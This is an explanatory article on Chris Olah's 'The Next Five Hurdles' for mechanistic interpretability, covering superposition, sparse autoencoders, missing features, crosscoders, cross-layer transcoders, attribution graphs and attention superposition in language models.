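# Chris Olah's "The Next Five Hurdles" for mechanistic interpretability

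## What the note says and the ideas it assumes

"The Next Five Hurdles" is a short note published on 31 July 2024 by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. It is about mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer neural networks, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Training adjusts a network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the network does its task well, but nobody writes down the method it ends up with. Olah names five obstacles that still stood in the way of understanding that method with the techniques of mid-2024: missing features, cross-layer superposition, attention superposition, interference weights, and the step from small parts to the whole network.

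The note is a few paragraphs long and appears in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a bulletin where the company's interpretability team posts early ideas and minor points that it may never write up as papers. The team asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Olah presents the list as his personal perspective and reports no experiments. He had co-written most of the papers whose methods the list relies on, and the hurdles are hard to understand without the vocabulary of those papers.

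### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a stack of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output number is the activation of one neuron.

Reading a network neuron by neuron often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The approach works for some neurons, such as those in vision models that respond to curves and little else.

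So they look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. The definition of such a property is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider counting any function of the input, any property that humans can interpret, or any property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. They use the last definition, though they admit it is slightly circular. The idea of a direction is more exact. If two features with directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ are active at strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

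A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out a computation. In a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, finding those weights takes some work because most layers have no direct connection to one another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has a residual stream, a running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers, which are the ordinary layers of neurons, then process each token separately. Reading from the stream and writing to it are both linear, so multiplying an earlier layer's output weights $W_O^1$ by a later layer's input weights $W_I^2$ gives a matrix of virtual weights, $W_I^2W_O^1$. Each entry is the direct linear effect of one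 component on another, however many layers lie between them.

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it and reading from it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream and another 100 per dimension have yet to read from it.

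Attention layers consist of heads that work in parallel. At every position $j$, each head computes a value vector $v_j = W_Vx_j$ from the residual stream $x_j$. For the token at position $i$, it mixes these vectors into $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$ and adds $W_Or_i$ to that token's stream. It calculates the mixing weights separately, as $A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^TW_Q^TW_Kx)$. Researchers therefore separate each head into a QK circuit, which determines the positions it attends to, and an OV circuit, which determines what information it moves.

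An attention head's QK and OV circuits work separately, which can cause errors. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK circuit can make both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". But the OV circuit acts on "keep" alone, so the head raises the probability of both endings in both cases, and "keep … in bay" becomes more likely too. The 2021 paper reports many errors of this kind in one-layer models.

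### Superposition

Olah's note builds on the idea that many neurons are polysemantic because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the features overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network that uses these directions can represent more features, but the features interfere with one another, so when one is active, others appear to be slightly active as well.

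Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect on purpose by training a very small network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

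A regular pentagon shows why superposition works better for rare features. Five features are assigned directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart, and each feature is read by projecting the activation vector onto its direction. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the other two are cos 144°, or about −0.81. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 sets all four false readings to zero. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, has a reading of 0.62. The scheme works as long as features are rarely active together. Rare features are therefore the natural candidates for superposition, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

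These toy networks show that superposition can arise in training, and that at least simple computations, such as taking an absolute value, can run on features stored this way. They show less about language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and some researchers later doubted the whole superposition account.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

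If superposition makes neurons unreadable, the remedy is to take an activation vector and recover the larger set of features packed into it. This problem has more unknowns than equations, but it can be solved if nearly all the features are zero on any given input. Methods that exploit this sparsity are called dictionary learning, and the most common is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, which stays unchanged. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the version that was current when Olah wrote. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation vector with $D$ entries and let $F$, the number of features, be much larger than $D$. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

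$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i}$$

Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise a loss, which is the average of $R + \lambda S$ over many activation vectors. Here $R$ is a reconstruction term and $S$ a sparsity term:

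$$R = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|_2^2 \qquad\qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i}\|_2\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The reconstruction term penalises any difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity term penalises activity, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each vector from few features. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i}\|_2$, the length of a feature's direction, the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the directions to match. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The loss doesn't measure whether the features correspond to anything a person can recognise, so people have to check that afterwards by inspecting them.

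Stronger dictionary-learning methods than the SAE exist, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE partly because it can handle very large datasets, and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot use. An SAE has much the same form as an MLP layer, so the two should be similarly able to separate features.

They had also tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. They gave up because training can favor ambiguous neurons even without superposition, which left them with taking apart models that were already trained. For example, a model might have one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally likely features that never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss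 of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The ambiguous neuron gives the lower loss, so training favors it.

Bricken and colleagues first worked with a small model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, most of them far easier to interpret than the neurons. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE's training data contained only text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance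 in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

### The path and its five hurdles

These results changed the ranking of open problems, which is why Olah took stock when he did. He writes that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem. Scalability, the question of how to get from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model, might have come second, with attention superposition a "very tertiary" third. This matches Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), which described the team's research as focused on superposition and singled out scalability among the challenges beyond it. By July 2024 he saw very significant progress on superposition. He credited the two Anthropic papers on SAEs and outside work, including *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features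 in Language Models* (2023), which applied the same method independently.

Olah imagines research proceeding in three steps. Researchers first find a model's interpretable features, then work out the circuits that compute those features from one another. Finally, they turn this microscopic account into a macroscopic one, which describes the model at a scale people can reason about.

Two of the hurdles make features hard to find. The first is missing features, which the model represents but the dictionary lacks. In a companion piece, Olah speculates that these may be the vast majority of features. The second is cross-layer superposition, in which a feature can be spread across several layers, so a dictionary trained on one layer captures only part of it.

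The next two hurdles concern circuits. Attention superposition is the same problem in attention layers, where several heads may together produce a single meaningful pattern of attention while each also contributes to other patterns. Interference weights are virtual weights that exist only because circuits share limited space, and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anyone reading a circuit from the weights has to distinguish interference weights from the ones that matter.

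The remaining hurdle is the old problem of scalability, or how to get from understanding small parts to understanding the whole network. The problem had already appeared in the 2021 framework, in about the simplest possible transformer, with one layer and no MLP neurons. Every weight in that model has a readable meaning once multiplied out, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's OV matrix has around 2.5 billion entries to read.

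The list, compared with the ranking from a year earlier, shows that superposition has changed form more than it has gone away. SAEs had eased its basic form, which occurs within one layer. Cross-layer and attention superposition are the same phenomenon in places a single-layer SAE does not reach, and interference weights are a by-product of it. Olah also allows for a final challenge after all five hurdles, which is to actually understand the network.

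Olah was nonetheless optimistic, for two reasons. First, the problems were relatively unexplored, so easy gains seemed plausible. The small size of the field supports this. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that perhaps 50 full-time positions in the world were devoted to mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on its own team. Second, the hurdles do not necessarily block one another. Basic superposition had held up nearly all the work that depended on solving it, since there is little point in tracing circuits between neurons that each mean several things. Olah thought researchers could work on the new problems in parallel while also pursuing the final goal of understanding networks, and that progress on any of the problems would make that goal easier to reach.

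Attention superposition illustrates that claim well, because the team had already studied it without a dictionary of features. The January edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which also sets out the team's priorities for the following months, contains a toy model in which two attention heads have to do the work of five. Much else on Olah's list appears there in some form. The team reports scaling dictionary learning to models with billions of parameters, and asks outside researchers for a toy language model that exhibits cross-layer superposition. It also proposes compressing a cleanly readable network into a smaller one and comparing their weights, which is close to the question of interference weights. In July, Olah mainly added the path and placed each problem on it.

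A much broader list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed in September 2025. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published it in a machine-learning journal. It sorts the field's problems into three groups: improving the methods, applying them to specific goals, and addressing the social and technical questions around the work. All five of Olah's hurdles belong to the first group. He assumes that a mechanistic understanding of neural networks is worth having and discusses only the obstacles to it.

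## Features not yet found and features spread across layers

### How many features are missing

Olah uses San Francisco to estimate how many features the dictionaries of 2024 lacked. "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a note in the same Anthropic bulletin as the list of hurdles, describes an SAE with 13 million features, a few of which respond to particular neighbourhoods of the city. Claude's knowledge of the city is much more detailed. It includes small coffee shops and where streets cross, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. Olah concludes that the model has at least a hundred times more features than the SAE had found, or more than a billion.

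The weak step is assuming that the model has a separate feature for everything it knows about. Templeton and colleagues point out that features can combine. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state together pick out New York City. A model could identify a coffee shop in the same way, from features for cafés, the neighbourhood and parts of the name. If so, the true number of features could be well below a billion.

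The evidence that dictionaries miss rare concepts is firmer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude described each feature, and a human rater judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough, but its largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

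They also tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, and compared the results with how often each name appeared in the training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of live features (those that ever fire). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have a 50% chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

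The computing power needed to train an SAE grows faster than its dictionary. If the SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to $N$, and so must the computation per token. A dictionary a hundred times larger would then take about ten thousand times as much computing power. Olah thought that features rarer than some threshold might stay out of reach, like dark matter in astronomy, unless dictionary learning became orders of magnitude more efficient.

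Later tests suggest that size isn't the only problem. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one by Korznikov and colleagues in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, then trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 features. When some directions were active far more often than others, as is probably true of concepts in text, two common SAE variants explained 71% of the variance but found only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The best design tested found 43%. Packing 32 features into each dimension is a hard test, and real features are unlikely to point in independent random directions. But the result shows that a dictionary can be large enough and rebuild activations fairly well, yet miss most of the rare features.

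### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Engels and colleagues, uses "dark matter" in a different sense, to mean the SAE's reconstruction error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. A feature too rare to find adds to this error only on the few tokens where it is active. The error occurs on nearly every token, so something else may be contributing.

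Engels and colleagues studied one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and fitted the unexplained share of the variance as $0.186 + 2.708\,F^{-0.317}$, where $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary. The formula gives about 31% for 16,000 features, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion, so the last thousandfold increase would reduce the error by only about three percentage points. The floor of 18.6% is extrapolated beyond the dictionary sizes they measured, and nobody has proved that it is irreducible.

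They also found that the error is far from random. A linear function of the original activation predicted part of the error vector, with an average $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the dictionary, and predicted the error's squared length much better, with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.95. As dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, the predictable part of the error shrank while the rest stayed about the same size. Large dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

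Engels and colleagues explain this by dividing the error into features that the SAE hasn't learned, a dense component that no sparse dictionary would capture, and a part that the SAE itself introduces. This division assumes that the SAE's own contribution is not linearly predictable. If the division is roughly right, finding all of Olah's rare features would still leave much of the activations unexplained.

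### Whether there is a fixed list to complete

The idea of missing features assumes that the model has a definite set of them. Larger dictionaries do contain features for some new concepts. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in their two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest. They also found feature splitting, in which one feature becomes several narrower ones. A single "San Francisco" feature in the dictionary of 1 million features became two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million.

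Splitting might mean that a larger dictionary resolves detail that was already there, but it can also come from the training objective. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, generated data from two underlying features. They showed that, for most settings of the sparsity penalty, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features scored better than the best dictionary of two.

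A related fault, feature absorption, can arise when a model has one direction $\mathbf{w}_1$ for "begins with S" and another, $\mathbf{w}_2$, for the word "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles, and the activation on "short" is $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$. A dictionary with the same two directions needs two active features, for a sparsity penalty of 2. A dictionary that replaces $\mathbf{w}_2$ with $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$ needs only one, of length $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favors the second, which has the lower penalty. Its "begins with S" feature then does not activate on "short", even though the word begins with S. Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

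Dictionaries can also differ between training runs on the same data. In one comparison by Leask and colleagues, 94% of the features in a dictionary of 3,072 had a close match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that recur across runs carried most of the useful information. The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface forms of text, and their individual directions changed from run to run but stayed within subspaces that did recur. This complicates the search for rare features, because those are the ones that tend to differ between runs.

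Some features may not be single directions. Engels and colleagues found that language models place the days of the week around a circle. Every point on the circle gives a direction, so counting each direction as a feature would give infinitely many. Olah discussed this work in the July 2024 bulletin and thought that most interpretability methods could adapt to such features, as long as features still add together and their strength still corresponds to length. The circle may instead result from squeezing several correlated one-dimensional features together.

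Other methods may give a stable count. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) split a small language model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components. When they varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of live features rose with dictionary size. However, the model had only 67 million parameters, and the components are pieces of computation, which need not match concepts one to one.

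### Why a feature may not belong to one layer

Olah's second hurdle concerns where to look. If two neighbouring layers compute functions $g_1$ and $g_2$, the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ becomes

$$\mathbf{x} + g_1(\mathbf{x}) + g_2\big(\mathbf{x} + g_1(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

after both. The second layer sees what the first has added, but it may not need it. When $g_1(\mathbf{x})$ makes little difference to the second layer, the result is close to $\mathbf{x} + g_1(\mathbf{x}) + g_2(\mathbf{x})$, and the two layers act like two halves of one wider layer.

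Features spread across layers should be common in deep models. If a model has 100 layers and its circuits are fewer than ten steps deep, most neighbouring layers can't be successive steps of the same circuit. Training then puts little pressure on the model to keep all the neurons for a feature in one layer, so superposition can spread across layers as it does across neurons. Templeton and colleagues studied the residual stream partly to reduce this problem, because the stream collects the output of all earlier layers.

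Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on many layers at once. A crosscoder reads the activations $\mathbf{a}^l$ of every layer $l$ and computes a single set of feature activations:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l \mathbf{W}^l_{enc}\,\mathbf{a}^l + \mathbf{b}_{enc}\Big)$$

It then rebuilds each layer separately from the same features, as $\hat{\mathbf{a}}^l = \mathbf{W}^l_{dec}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^l_{dec}$. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties over all the layers:

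$$\sum_l \|\mathbf{a}^l - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^l\|^2 + \sum_i f_i \sum_l \|\mathbf{W}^l_{dec,i}\|$$

A feature can therefore point in a different direction in each layer and still count as one feature, as long as it is active on the same inputs.

A crosscoder removes duplicate features across layers. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present in five layers, and the model combines them into feature 3, which is present in the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer would find 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, and most of the connections between them would only show that a feature persists from one layer to the next. An ideal crosscoder would find three features.

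On an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features. But each crosscoder feature takes 18 times as much compute to train, and in large training runs the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Its clear advantage was that it needed far fewer active features to describe the whole model at a given reconstruction error.

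It is less clear that the features were in cross-layer superposition. Most were strongest in one layer and weaker on either side, often fading gradually, and many were substantial in most layers. Lindsey and colleagues note that this would also happen if one layer produced a feature and later layers merely amplified it. *fmxcoders* (2026) adds to the doubt by reporting that in standard crosscoders, one or two layers on average effectively determine whether a feature is active, even though its decoder weights are spread evenly over the layers. The paper still argues that many features span several layers and that standard crosscoders miss them. No one has yet measured how common Olah's second hurdle is in real models.

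### From cross-layer transcoders to attribution graphs

Crosscoders describe what a model represents. To trace how it computes, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $\mathbf{x}^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

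$$\mathbf{a}^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}^\ell_{enc}\,\mathbf{x}^\ell\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \mathbf{W}^{\ell'\to\ell}_{dec}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared error in $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell$ plus a penalty, $\lambda\tanh(c\,\|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell)$, for each feature. Because tanh levels off, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

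The largest CLTs had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the smaller model with the CLT, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easy cases.

Half is too low for studying particular answers, so for each prompt they build a local replacement model. It keeps the original's attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at the values they took on that prompt, and adds back whatever the CLT got wrong as an error term at each layer and token. Its output then matches the original exactly, by construction. With everything else fixed, features affect one another linearly, and an attribution graph is a drawing of those effects. The nodes are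 the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(\mathbf{W}^{\ell_s\to\ell}_{dec,s}\big)^{T} \mathbf{J}_{\ell}\, \mathbf{W}^{\ell_t}_{enc,t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the two features' layers. $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ is the linear map from layer $\ell$ at the source's token to the target's layer and token, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The sum measures how much everything the source writes matches what the target reads. A feature's incoming edge weights add up to its input before the JumpReLU threshold.

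The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, typically removing nine in ten nodes and losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the main paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying each word's first letter, to the output. The graphs don't show why attention heads attend to particular tokens.

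Ameisen and colleagues measured what the graphs capture by comparing the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with ordinary transcoders that were trained one layer at a time and had the same total number of features.

| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score: share of influence from prompt to output along paths that avoid error nodes | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score: share of the input to nodes, weighted by importance, that does not come from errors | 0.80 | 0.78 |
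| Average path length from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The improvement in the first row is large, but the second row shows that CLTs explain each step hardly any better. Shi and colleagues suggest that the shorter paths have fewer chances to run into an error, and a rough calculation supports them. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, a path of 2.3 steps keeps $0.80^{2.3}$, or about 60%. With the per-layer figures of 78% and 3.7 steps, a path keeps $0.78^{3.7}$, or about 40%. Both results are close to the measured scores, so the advantage of CLTs depends heavily on whether the shorter paths are real.

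The graphs also fail on some prompts. When a user hid a request for malware in oddly capitalised and misspelt text, nearly all the nodes on the request were error nodes, and the graph did not show why the model refused. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Whether the replacement computes in the same way

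A transcoder can predict a layer's output without computing it the way the layer does, just as two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods. An SAE carries less of this risk because it only describes activations. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Olah admits he underappreciated how much changed when the field moved from modelling representations to modelling computation.

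The toy model computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number: $|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. Most inputs are zero and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds almost exactly the right features. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this one example and produces the whole answer for it, although the original network processes the example like any other. Memorising the example reduces the sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of three. The effect grew with more repetition and stronger pressure for sparsity.

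Olah also tried to prevent memorisation by penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. A Jacobian records how each output would respond to a small change in each input. On the repeated example, each of the true layer's outputs depends on one input, while the memorising feature makes each output depend on all three. This removed the memorising feature, although the remaining features were slightly distorted. The penalty is unlikely to be a complete solution for real models, since Olah expects superposition to blur their Jacobians and doesn't think a transcoder should match them perfectly.

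An ordinary transcoder has limited scope for this kind of error because each layer starts again from the model's true activations, but a CLT has more freedom. Suppose a model uses A to work out B, and B to work out C. A CLT feature that detects A can write B's contribution to one layer and C's to a later one, with no feature for B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports this failure in a toy model with Boolean (true-or-false) inputs, where the true circuit is known. The CLTs turned deep, multi-step circuits into sums of shallow single steps that gave the right outputs.

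Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case in a real model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark kept strengthening one another. The CLT's graph didn't show this chain. Collapsing a chain is useful when it is only one feature repeating itself, so a short path in a graph could be a good simplification or a false account, and it isn't possible to tell which from the graph alone.

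Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs' predictions with experiments on the original model. When they switched off one feature and measured the effect on another, the sizes of the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the predictions. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for a feature's effects on nearby layers than for its effects many layers later.

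Another check is to run the method on a mechanism that people already understand. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna and colleagues had already found neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The CLT found features for large numbers and later dates, but the most influential one promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years between 1706 and 1714, and promoted end years from about 1710 to 1730.

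Many narrow features could still together make a correct comparison, and Goodfire notes that looking at one feature at a time may mislead. The researchers also chose the features from a single prompt, the one with 1711, which favours features specific to that period. Even so, the graph would give a reader a different picture of the mechanism from the one Hanna and colleagues found in the neurons. Splitting may be partly responsible. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku say "during". They used twelve prompts that the model completes with that word and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

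These checks cover a few models and tasks, and the clearest failures come from toy models. Independent audits exist for SAEs, but in September 2026 Shi and colleagues could find no comparable audit of how faithful CLTs or attribution graphs are.

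## Attention spread across heads and weights that are only interference

### Why a head may not be the right unit

The attribution graphs of early 2025 show that information moved from one token to another, but not why an attention head attended to the source token. Olah's third hurdle is that heads may be as hard to interpret as polysemantic neurons, which would make it difficult to fill this gap by describing heads one at a time.

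Researchers hope to find units they call attentional features. Each would consist of one rule for which tokens attend to which and the information that moves between them. If a model needs more rules than it has heads, it may store them in superposition.

Suppose heads 1 and 2 each implement half of rule A, while head 1 also contributes to rule B and head 2 to rule C. Head 1's attention pattern then mixes A and B, and head 2's mixes A and C. Switching off head 1 weakens A without removing it, and also damages B. Anyone who studies the heads one at a time finds two heads with unclear functions and may never notice rule A.

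The toy model Anthropic described in January 2024 shows that such an arrangement can arise. The researchers generated random attention patterns and OV weights for five heads and trained a small network to mix them into two heads. The five ended up in a geometry much like that of ordinary superposition, though usually only when the OV weights were sparse. The researchers gave the network the five attention patterns, whereas a real head has to compute its own.

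### Looking for attentional features in a real model

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, an April update from Anthropic, looked for the effect in a language model. They first trained a wide layer of simple heads to imitate a real attention layer, but couldn't get the training to work well. They then built the multitoken transcoder, which borrows the original heads' attention patterns and lets each feature mix them. Let $A^h_{ts}$ be how strongly head $h$ at token $t$ attends to token $s$, and let $f_i(\mathbf{x}_s)$ be the activation of feature $i$ at token $s$. Leaving out biases, the predicted output at token $t$ is

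$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_t = \sum_i \mathbf{d}_i \sum_{s \le t}\Big(\sum_h c_{ih}\,A^h_{ts}\Big) f_i(\mathbf{x}_s)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that the feature writes, and the learned numbers $c_{ih}$ determine how much it uses each head.

They trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. Many features had interpretable attention patterns. One attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. Others carried out induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. These relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction.

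To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times the L0 at equal error, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. They took this as moderate evidence that attentional features span heads. Features that can mix patterns also have more freedom to fit the data, which may explain part of their lower L0 but less obviously explains why they were clearer.

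Jermyn and colleagues also trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. One SAE over both layers needed about half the L0 of two separate ones. The team took this as evidence that attention features span layers too. But features persist in the residual stream, so heads in both layers may be reading the same information. A shared dictionary would then need fewer active features even if the heads never worked together.

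Multitoken transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain how those patterns form. Jermyn and colleagues thought this was the main problem left. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, for example, it has to attend to one of the options, and the interesting logic is in which one it picks. Their first attempt matched each query-side feature with only one key-side feature. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of its performance, and adding more features didn't reduce the error.

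### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, dropped the one-to-one matching in July. Before the softmax, a head's score for a query token $q$ and a key token $k$ is $\mathbf{x}_q^T\mathbf{W}_Q^T\mathbf{W}_K\mathbf{x}_k$, up to a constant factor. An SAE expresses each residual-stream vector as a sum of active features, a bias and an error, so the score multiplies out to

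$$\sum_i\sum_j f_i(\mathbf{x}_q)\,f_j(\mathbf{x}_k)\;\mathbf{d}_i^T\mathbf{W}_Q^T\mathbf{W}_K\mathbf{d}_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

If 100 features are active on each token, the double sum has 10,000 terms, and researchers can list them from largest to smallest. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the factor after the two activations depends only on the model's weights. This factor is therefore a virtual weight for that pair of features and is the same on every prompt.

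Knowing why a head attended somewhere is useful only if we also know what that attention was used for. Kamath and colleagues therefore added each head's contribution to every edge of the attribution graph. Information can pass between distant layers through a huge number of chains of heads, so they placed SAE features at every layer, which leaves only single heads between features in neighbouring layers. This change loses the linear influence through MLP layers that transcoders provided.

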